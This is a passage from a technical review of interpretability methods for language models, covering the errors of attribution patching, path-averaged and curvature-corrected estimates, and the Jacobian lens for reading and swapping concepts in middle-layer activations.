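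They tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, by replacing everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survived. On "The keys on the cabinet", where the model must choose a plural verb, the single-gradient circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG found faithful circuits with far fewer edges. On the task of naming a capital city's country, EAP-IG circuits kept at least 20 percentage points more of the behaviour than single-gradient circuits at every size. On the task with Mary and John, both kinds of circuit levelled off at about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%.

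A path also helps when the output measure has zero gradient before any replacement. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their normal values. Before any replacement this divergence is 0, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates zero for every component. A path avoids this because the gradients at the blended prompts are not zero.

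EAP-IG finds better circuits, but Hanna and colleagues found that its errors in estimating each replacement were not consistently smaller. Its estimates correlated better with the real effects, above 0.8 on every task, and it was better at picking out the top 50 or so edges. Over all the edges, however, its ranking agreed less well with real patching than the single-gradient ranking did.

The choice of path helps explain this. Activation patching replaces one activation and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, whereas EAP-IG changes all the tokens together. For $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ at (1, 2), the path scores for changing both inputs together were 4 and 3, while removing each input alone lowered the function by 7 and 6. A path that changes one input while holding the other fixed gives 7 and 6.

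EAP-IG has another source of error inside the network. It moves the embeddings in a straight line from one prompt to the other, but the resulting activations generally don't move in a straight line, so multiplying an average gradient by the total change in an activation only approximates the integral.

A cruder method, averaging only the gradients at the two prompts, matched or beat EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. For the saturated attention weight, this average gives −0.43, half of the true change. That is still a poor estimate, but it is 22 times larger than the original one and might be enough to avoid a false negative.

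Gradients can also be averaged along a path that doesn't join two prompts. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) pushed models towards or away from refusing requests by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, and averaged gradients over ten increasing strengths of that vector. In three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the most important 8% to 11% of edges recovered 85% of the vector's effect on which tokens the model preferred.

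### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang start from the error instead. For a change $\delta = a' - a$ in one activation, the true effect is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $M$ with respect to that activation. The first term is the attribution-patching estimate, so the other two are its error. If the Hessian changes smoothly along the path, the remainder is at most a constant times the cube of the length of $\delta$. Halving the change in the activation then divides the curvature term by about four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

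For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the full Hessian has nearly 17 million entries, but the formula needs only the vector $H\delta$, the *Hessian-vector product*. We can get this by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiating the result, so the correction takes a second backward pass. Zhang and Wang measured the total time at just under three times that of ordinary attribution patching.

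The same calculation gives a warning sign. They define a *reliability score*

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^T H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|},$$

which is the size of the curvature term relative to the original estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate.

For the saturated attention weight, the curvature term is −0.079 and the original estimate is −0.020, so the score is 4. The score correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but adding the correction gives only −0.098, a ninth of the true change. So a high score doesn't mean one correction will be enough.

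In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components above the threshold had errors that large. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation, where even a large relative error tends to be small in absolute terms.

In one example from GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names had the 7th largest real effect, 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, low enough for a search to miss it. Its reliability score was 1.3. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

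### Where the bending happens

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network after the component rather than to the component's own activation function. Their reason is that the whole network's curvature with respect to a neuron's input was much larger than the neuron's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

This comparison leaves out an important factor. Let $z$ be the neuron's input, $f$ its activation function and $h = f(z)$ its output. By the chain rule,

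$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(h)\,f''(z) + M''(h)\,f'(z)^2.$$

The neuron's own curvature $f''(z)$ is multiplied by $M'(h)$, which is how strongly the final output depends on the neuron. Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone. Since $M'(h)$ can be large or small, and positive or negative, the correlation between the two could be close to zero even if the activation function caused all of the curvature. Omitting $M'(h)$ would also explain why their correction based on $f''(z)$ gave errors of more than 750%.

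Measurements by Kramár and colleagues suggest that most of the error for a typical neuron comes from linearizing its activation function. Replacing a neuron's input has the same real effect as replacing the corresponding output, but estimating that effect from the output avoids the linearization. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% when they used the inputs and 6% when they used the outputs. For neurons, they remove this source of error by taking the derivative with respect to the output, and their fix for attention works in the same way.

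For attention heads, Zhang and Wang replaced the head's output, which the model first passes through a linear map. Any nonlinearity in the effect of this replacement must come from later in the network, so their explanation does apply to heads.

### Several short corrections or a path average

When one correction overshoots, Zhang and Wang divide the replacement into $K$ equal steps and apply the first- and second-order terms at the start of each:

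$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^T H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta.$$

The error bound shrinks as $1/K^2$. This method is also a path average, with a curvature term added at each point. The next table compares the methods on the attention weight, where the true change is −0.878.

| Estimate | Backward passes | Result |
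|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 1 | −0.020 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | 2 | −0.098 |
| Average of the slopes at both ends | 2 | −0.430 |
| Average slope at 5 midpoints | 5 | −0.887 |
| Slope and curvature in 5 steps | 10 | −0.920 |
| Average slope at 10 midpoints | 10 | −0.881 |

With ten backward passes, the midpoint average is clearly more accurate here than the curvature method. For smooth functions in general, its error is about a sixteenth as large for the same amount of compute once the steps are short.

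Zhang and Wang found the two about equally good in language models. They measured the average error for the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Path average, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
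| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, greater number | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

Five corrected steps and a ten-point path average were statistically tied in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The corrected steps did better in the other two, by a fraction of a percentage point. Both methods did very well on the two-name task in most models, which is good evidence that the original errors there came from curvature.

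The fact-recall results are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang's path average moves one head at a time, so it should approach the head's exact effect as the number of points grows. In Gemma-2-2B, both it and the corrected steps still had an error of 41%. Since two different approximations agree so closely, both have probably converged, and most of the remaining error must have another cause. In a similar case, the names task in Pythia-410M, going from ten points to 35 slightly increased the error, to 18.5%.

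Possible causes include rounding and a mismatch between what the estimate changes and what the real replacement changes. Whatever the cause, attribution patching's errors of 42% to 69% on fact recall greatly overstate how nonlinear the models' responses are.

### What the corrections cost

Zhang and Wang didn't run the path average on the Llama model because they estimated it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. The model has 1,024 attention heads, so using ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. They put the single curvature correction at 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task across the larger models.

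Averaging derivatives along a path for one component at a time makes little sense as a shortcut. Each point on the path requires a forward and a backward pass, while actually replacing the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Computing a separate curvature correction for every component has the same problem.

Zhang and Wang describe a way to avoid the separate calculations. They compute one Hessian-vector product with all the components changing at once, and read off a correction for each. But this shared product includes interactions between the components, so the corrected estimates are not generally the effects of removing each component alone. For example, for the function $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ at (1, 2), the linear estimates for setting the inputs to zero are −8 and −6. Separate curvature corrections of 1 and 0 give −7 and −6, the exact effects of the single removals.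 The shared calculation gives corrections of 4 and 3, and so estimates of −4 and −3, which are the path scores for removing both inputs together.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a later paper from the same group, reports timings for separate corrections. It estimated the effects of all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B on the task with two names. The path and curvature methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Errors in this table are totals over the layer, as a share of the total real effect.

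| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One curvature correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| Five corrected steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Path average with 8 points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 |
| Real patching, 256 neurons, with a shift for the rest | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Real patching, all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons along a path took longer than actually replacing all 14,336. The original estimates were also much better for neurons than for the most important attention heads, perhaps because replacing a single neuron usually changes much less.

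### Measuring a few replacements for real

The second-to-last row of the table is Guided-AP, the method this paper proposes. It has a budget of 256 real replacements and uses 64 of them to measure a representative sample of neurons. It then adds the median error of those neurons' estimates to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't measure. It uses the other 192 replacements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

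This works because the errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. In tests on three models of 9 to 32 billion parameters, the shift reduced the error by 11% to 26% compared with spending the same time on real replacements for the largest estimates. The sample must be representative, though. Basing the shift on the neurons with the largest estimates increased the total error in eight of nine settings.

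Several other methods for finding circuits change the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from different rules for passing credit backwards. On the task with two names, in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters, it approximated real patching better than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. These are large components, where a linear estimate can err most. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 45% for residual-stream vectors and 4% for attention heads.

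*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses a different problem in attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens that carry the same information. If we lower the score of one, the softmax shifts weight to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore close to zero, even though the output depends on having at least one of the tokens. Its method, GIM, changes how the gradient passes through the softmax and the normalization layers so that such tokens get credit. The paper reports that GIM locates circuits better than earlier methods.

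But Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than ordinary attribution patching for the most important attention heads in 12 of 13 tests. Both results can be right. If a second token can take over, replacing only the first has little effect, so a small estimate is correct for that replacement. A method that still gives the first token credit may be better at finding everything the circuit uses but worse at predicting the effect of replacing one part.

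More accurate individual estimates can also produce better circuits. Zhang and Wang used MIB, a public benchmark for locating circuits, to compare single gradients, EAP-IG and five corrected steps on six combinations of model and task. The corrected steps, which they computed separately for each edge, gave the best circuits on both of the benchmark's measures in five of the six combinations. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the task with two names, where EAP-IG recovered much more of the model's performance.

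### Averaging the estimates over prompts

Path averages and curvature corrections can correct the error from making a large change within one prompt, but the resulting estimates still apply only to that prompt and its replacement. Researchers who want to know what a component does across a task usually average its estimated effects over many prompts, and one might hope that the errors cancel.

Errors in attribution patching often don't cancel when estimates are averaged over prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that the estimates for an attention head tend to have similar errors on different prompts of the same task. For instance, if a head's attention starts out saturated in every prompt, every estimate is too small, and so is their average. In two Qwen models, the researchers measured these recurring errors on one set of prompts and used them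 to correct the average effects on another. On fact completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%.

The correction can also make estimates less accurate, as it did by 52% for one Qwen model's average effects on the task with two names. The researchers had measured real effects mainly where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not have been typical of the other prompts.

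## Averaging Jacobians over a corpus of text: the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens turns an activation from the middle of a language model into a ranked list of words. It uses one fixed matrix per layer, computed by averaging the Jacobians from that layer to the last layer over a thousand passages of text. Researchers using the lens average the derivatives before applying them to an activation from some other text, whereas in attribution patching they multiply each gradient by a change within the same prompt and then average the resulting estimates.

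In Anthropic's Claude models, the lens finds concepts that the model uses but doesn't include in its output, and editing those concepts often changes the model's answer. Its advantage over simpler methods is less consistent in open models. In a direct comparison of averaged and exact local Jacobians, each did better on some tasks.

### One matrix per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians for a narrower purpose. They wanted to know how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it, as when it completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject in some middle layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final-layer vector that determines the next word. Linearizing $F$ at one subject $s_0$ gives

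$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b,$$

where $W$ is the Jacobian at $s_0$ and $b = F(s_0) - Ws_0$. They computed $W$ and $b$ for eight examples of the same relation and averaged each of them. If the averaged map captures "plays the instrument", it should turn the vector for a new musician into one that decodes to that musician's instrument.

The averaged map changed the output too little, so they multiplied $W$ by a constant greater than 1, chosen once for each model. They connect the shortfall to layer normalization, which stops changes in a vector's length from passing through the network.

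Flat regions would cause the same shortfall. Suppose the function is the sigmoid and the examples lie at −6 and 6. The slope is 0.0025 at both points, so the average slope predicts a rise of 0.03 between them, but the true rise is 0.995. An average along the path between them would include the steep middle. An average over real examples includes only slopes at activations the model produces, and Janiak and colleagues found that many of those activations lie on plateaus.

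Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in the open model GPT-J, using only facts that the model completed correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map chose the same first token as the model for most subjects. It did badly on others, such as a company's CEO, so the model must retrieve those facts in a less linear way. Averaging eight Jacobians worked better than fitting a linear regression to eight examples. This is unsurprising, because each Jacobian supplies a whole matrix of slopes, while each example gives the regression only one pair of vectors.

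*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for relations between different forms of a word, multiplying by the mean Jacobian alone did nearly as well as also adding the constant $b$.

### From one relation to text in general

All eight examples in such an average put the subject to the same use. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic removed that restriction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

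$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t \le t'.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual-stream vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at position $t' \ge t$. The average covers every such pair $(t, t')$ in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. Each passage has 8,256 pairs, so the full average can include about eight million Jacobians.

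We can pick one coordinate of the final vector, sum its values over all target positions, and run one backward pass to get the derivatives of that sum with respect to every source position at every layer. We then repeat this for each coordinate. A residual stream 2,560 numbers wide needs 2,560 backward passes per passage of text, but the averaged matrices only need to be computed once for each model.

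Reading an activation $h$ then takes one matrix multiplication, followed by the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Like the simplified map for morphology, the formula has no constant term. It also needs no scaling constant, because the final normalization cancels any overall factor in $J_\ell$. The lens can therefore rank words but can't predict how much the output will change.

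For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. In a scenario about blackmail, for instance, it showed the fragment "black".

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians to separate the model's "general disposition to verbalize a given concept" from how the model uses that concept in one prompt. In the prompt about webs, strengthening the spider signal should make "8" more likely. In most other texts about spiders, it should make "spider" and related words more likely, and they want the average to keep that tendency.

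### Finding words the model does not say

Two older methods also read words from middle layers. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the unembedding directly to the activation, which is the same as replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. It works reasonably well near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the residual stream. The *tuned lens* uses a linear map and a constant for each layer, both trained to reproduce the model's final prediction.

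To compare the three, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt has a known hidden word that the model should work out on the way to its output but not say. The sets cover two-step factual questions, translation, arithmetic, rhymes, typing errors, and unstated associations such as the emotion in a passage. A lens succeeds on a prompt if the hidden word is among its top $k$ words at any layer, and the overall score combines results across many values of $k$.

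In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens scored best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step questions and associations, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes.

The tuned lens tends to skip to the answer. On a question with the hidden word "Mars" and the answer "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, which is reasonable if the goal is to find hidden steps, but it means we can't use agreement with the model's output to judge whether a readout is right.

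In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the next token.

### Removing and swapping concepts

A word in the readout might only be correlated with what the model is doing. Researchers can test whether the model uses the concept by editing the activation. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream, called the *lens vector* for one token. Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the activation along the hidden word's lens vector and measured how much the output probabilities changed. On the two-step questions, they changed about twice as much as when the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction was removed.

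They also swapped one concept for another. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". Its pseudoinverse $V^+$ gives the activation's two coordinates along them, $c = V^+h$. If $c'$ is the same pair in the opposite order, the edited activation is

$$h' = h + V(c' - c).$$

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two lens vectors unchanged. After it, the model's answer to the question about legs changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new hidden word 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the other two lenses worked less often in all three models.

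Swapping the hidden words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the hidden word before it has computed the answer. The success of the hidden-word swap alone would not show this, because the "spider" vector might already contain a little of the answer "8".

In a harder test, Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap in different questions. If the "France" vector represents the country in general, replacing it with "China" should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. They tried four questions for each of four kinds of concept, for a total of 192 swaps.

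| Kind of concept | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Numbers | 0 of 48 |

Most of the successes in the middle row came from months. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total from 76 to 101. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly present in the activation, as it was for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way or represent them along directions that the lens vectors miss.

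Number vectors are sometimes useful, though. When the model had to say how many characters were in a line of text, swapping the vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Lens vectors make up a small part of an activation but account for much of its effect on these answers. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each hidden word by averaging activations over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all the hidden words. They split this representation into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens-vector part accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the lens-vector part at its original value.

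A word can also appear in the readout without affecting what the model does. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so the researchers could not tell from the readout alone which tasks depended on the "Spanish" vector.

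Removing many lens vectors at once produced a similar split between tasks. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

### How many prompts the average needs

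The lens doesn't need a large corpus. Gurnee and colleagues built versions using 1 to 1,000 prompts, and about 10 were enough to outperform the logit lens and the tuned lens. More prompts brought modest improvements. If the prompts are independent, going from 10 to 1,000 should reduce the sampling error in each entry of the matrix by a factor of ten, so most of that error evidently has little effect on which words the lens ranks highest.

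Wang and Reid (2026) report a similar result in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They fitted the lens to Pythia-2.8B, a small open transformer, using 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, and compared it with an earlier fit on 16 prompts from a different corpus. The two fits' scores for finding hidden words, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.016 on any of the six sets.

Averaging matters even for a lens built from a single 128-token prompt, which is already an average over as many as 8,256 pairs of positions. The source positions hold different tokens with different text before them, so much of the variation between contexts averages out.

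The one-prompt lens also comes from a different text than the activation it reads, so it isn't a pointwise derivative at that activation. The sweep changed only how many Jacobians researchers averaged, not where they computed them.

### The mean against the exact derivative

A direct test has to compute the Jacobian at the activation itself. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) did this in an appendix to *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, which is mainly about how far the lens depends on directions that real activations never take. They used the same six sets of prompts and three open models, Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. They averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text.

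The first four rows of this table measure how well each readout finds the hidden words, and the last two measure how closely it matches the model's output.

| Measure | Qwen, mean | Qwen, local | OLMo, mean | OLMo, local | LLaMA, mean | LLaMA, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word in first place | 19.5% | 29.5% | 20.4% | 28.6% | 30.5% | 23.8% |
| Hidden word in top 5 | 35.6% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 35.9% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
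| Hidden word in top 10 | 40.7% | 41.4% | 50.7% | 39.3% | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| Median rank, averaged over sets (lower is better) | 461.8 | 466.2 | 251.3 | 460.9 | 23.9 | 187.3 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from output (lower is better) | 10.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Cosine similarity to output | 0.405 | 0.373 | 0.485 | 0.402 | 0.606 | 0.520 |

The mean Jacobian did better in 11 of the 18 comparisons and the local one in 7. The local Jacobian had the lower divergence in all three models, which makes sense because it takes into account the current text, on which the output depends, but the mean Jacobian had the higher cosine similarity in all three. For finding hidden words, the local Jacobian did better on Qwen by most measures, the mean did better on LLaMA by all of them, and the results on OLMo were mixed.

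The results are much more regular when we look at the six sets separately. The next table gives the median rank of the hidden word (lower is better), with the mean Jacobian before the slash and the local Jacobian after it.

| Prompts | Qwen | OLMo | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 5 / 45 | 15 / 74 | 16 / 18 |
| Translation | 6 / 53 | 9 / 89 | 3 / 23 |
| Typing errors | 65.5 / 194.5 | 14.5 / 353 | 2 / 98.5 |
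| Arithmetic | 35 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 3 |
| Rhymes | 1.5 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Associations | 2,658 / 2,502.5 | 1,461.5 / 2,247.5 | 114.5 / 980.5 |

In every model, averaging helped with two-step questions, translation and typing errors, but hurt with arithmetic. Both methods found rhymes easily. On Qwen, the two methods nearly tie in overall rank only because both failed to find the associations, which contribute 443 of the mean Jacobian's overall rank of 461.8.

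Arithmetic may also explain the local Jacobian's lead in first places on OLMo. Its median rank of 1 means that it ranked the right number first in at least half of the arithmetic problems, while the mean Jacobian never did so in a closely related test. Since each set counts for a sixth of the total, this difference alone amounts to about eight percentage points, the whole of the lead.

Mackey and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text adds noise to a local Jacobian. This agrees with the reason Gurnee and colleagues gave for averaging, and it fits the results for translation and typing errors but not for arithmetic. Perhaps the effect of a number depends so heavily on the rest of the problem that averaging over ordinary text removes the information we need.

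The comparison covers only readouts, at five or six layers per model. Repeating the ablations and swaps with local directions would show whether the averaged directions are also better for editing.

### Later positions and other choices

Averaging over later target positions lets the lens pick up words the model may say later, as well as the next one. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the "lightning" vector to the activations on a user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named lightning only when it reported the thought in its reply. A derivative that covered only the next token would miss an effect like this.

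The later positions make less difference in practice than this example might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues got the same qualitative results when they counted only the effect at the source position. Only 128 of the 8,256 pairs in a passage link a position to itself, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* found that many of the largest Jacobians belong to these pairs or to pairs of near neighbours, so such pairs may dominate the average.

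The results also held up when other parts of the method changed. For Sonnet 4.5, the computation stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes adds noise to the readouts. Holding the attention patterns fixed during the backward pass can increase the effect of removing a lens vector. Leaving out the first few tokens of each passage did not meaningfully improve the results.

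Some of the Jacobians are far larger than the rest, so a few of them could determine the mean. Taking the median of each matrix entry instead gave fairly similar results, which is evidence that they don't.

### Open models and recurrent ones

Outside Anthropic's models, the Jacobian lens outperforms the logit lens less reliably. In tests by Mackey and colleagues, the Jacobian lens ranked the hidden word in its top ten more often than the logit lens did for Qwen (40% against 37%) and LLaMA (60% against 55%), but less often for OLMo (48% against 50%). It did better on two-step questions in all three models. On OLMo's arithmetic problems, the logit lens ranked the hidden number first in 68% of cases and the Jacobian lens in none.

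That failure on arithmetic doesn't occur in every model. Wang and Reid found that in Pythia, as in Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets, including arithmetic.

They also tried the Jacobian lens on Mamba models, which have no attention and instead carry information forward in a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size memory updated at every token. In the residual stream of Mamba-2, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on only three of the six sets. In Nemotron, which combines Mamba layers with attention, it beat the logit lens on one set.

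Wang and Reid then averaged Jacobians from the recurrent state to the final layer. This table gives some of the scores for Mamba-2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompts | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, residual stream | Jacobian lens, recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Translation | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 |
| Arithmetic | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Typing errors | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 |

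The state lens also had the best score on the other two sets. When the researchers shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the lens, the arithmetic score fell to 0.164, so the score depends on the matrix matching the state. A poor readout from the residual stream can therefore mean that the information is elsewhere in the model.

Including effects on later positions didn't always help. Wang and Reid compared two state lenses, one that includes the effect passing through the same layer's later states and one that leaves it out. They used each lens to edit concepts in 90 two-step questions. In a Mamba-3 model, edits made with the lens that leaves out this effect produced the intended answer 19 times, against 12 with the lens that includes it. In Mamba-1, the counts were 7 and 1.

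Swaps work much less well in these small models than in Claude. Using the coordinate swap on the same 90 questions, Wang and Reid got the intended answer 5 times in Pythia, 6 or 7 times in the Mamba models and 15 times in Nemotron. Limited ability explains part of this, since Pythia answered only 19 of the original questions correctly. But in a related test of 80 questions, no swap worked on the 19 that Pythia had answered correctly. In their earlier study of a larger transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, they succeeded on 47 of 90 questions with a slightly different edit.

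The swap exchanges two coordinates, so if the target concept is already the stronger of the two, the edit pushes the activation away from the target. Wang and Reid therefore tried an edit that always pushes towards the target. When the task was simply to name a member of a category, this edit raised the number of times the target was among the top five next tokens from 114 to 333 out of 335 in Mamba-2, and from 242 to 298 out of 399 in Pythia. The two edits differ in size, which may account for some of the gain.

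On two-step questions, this stronger edit often made the model say the concept itself. For example, after an edit from Einstein to Newton, the correct answer to a question about the person's first name is "Isaac", not "Newton". The averaged directions are better at making these models say a word than at making them reason with it.

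## What a corpus average of Jacobians measures

A Jacobian averaged over a corpus gives the average effect that a small push in any direction in a middle layer has on the final layer. This average is large only if the individual effects are large and mostly in the same direction. Effects whose direction varies from text to text cancel, even if they are large in each text.

Two theories from 2026 offer explanations of what remains after averaging. One describes the averaged Jacobian as an approximation to a linear regression. That would make the Jacobian lens closely related to the tuned lens, which is hard to reconcile with how different their readouts are. The other describes the averaged Jacobian by how large and consistent a direction's effects are. That description applies to any average of matrices, so the theory's value depends on the measurements that come with it.

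### Gradients that share a direction

Economists were averaging derivatives in the 1980s. Suppose a function depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum, $f(x) = g(b\cdot x)$. For instance, the chance that a person buys a car might depend on twice their income plus their savings, through some unknown curve $g$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f(x) = g'(b\cdot x)\,b.$$

The curve changes only the gradient's length and sign, so every gradient lies along $b$. Any weighted average of the gradients does too, unless the weighted average of $g'$ is zero. Powell, Stock and Stoker used this fact to estimate $b$ without knowing $g$ in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients* (1989). Stoker had given examples of such models in 1986. The method recovers $b$ only up to a scale factor, because $g$ can absorb a change in the scale of $b$.

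Powell and colleagues had only noisy observations of $f$, so they could not differentiate it directly. Estimating a derivative at one point from such data takes a huge sample when there are many variables. But they proved that the error of their average derivative estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ observations, as it does for an ordinary average.

We can compute a neural network's derivative exactly. If the network had the form $g(b\cdot x)$, a single nonzero gradient would give the direction of $b$, and averaging would add nothing. Averaging helps when gradients at different points share one part and differ in another. The case for the Jacobian lens depends on the assumption that derivatives in a language model are like this, with a concept's general tendency as the shared part and its use in each prompt as the part that varies.

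### Slopes that cancel

The function $f(x) = x^2$ has slope $2x$. If the data are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the slopes cancel and their average is 0, although the output depends entirely on $x$. This cancellation is the exception in the economists' result. For $(b\cdot x)^2$, every gradient lies along $b$, but the gradients cancel on data symmetric about 0. On data centred at 3, the average slope of $x^2$ is 6, so the average depends on where the data lie as well as on the function.

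The same thing could happen in a language model. A signal for "tall" should make "yes" more likely after "Is he tall?" and less likely after "Is he short?" If the two questions are equally common and the effects equally strong, the average effect on "yes" is zero, even though the signal determines both answers.

When a function depends on several weighted sums, the average gradient of one output gives only one direction. *On the acceleration of some empirical means with application to nonparametric regression* (2013) averages the gradient several times with different weights to find more than one direction. For $x^2$, weighting each slope by $x$ gives the average of $2x^2$, which is positive.

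Another way to avoid cancellation is to multiply each gradient by its own transpose before averaging:

$$G = E\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^T\big].$$

This matrix, $G$, is the *average gradient outer product*. For $(b\cdot x)^2$, each term is $4(b\cdot x)^2\,bb^T$, so the terms don't cancel and $G$ recovers the line along $b$. But a gradient and its negative give the same product, so $G$ doesn't show whether moving along $b$ raises or lowers the output. The diagonal of $G$ contains the mean squared slope for each input, which *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets as the input's importance. SmoothGrad-Squared computes the same quantity over noise instead of data.

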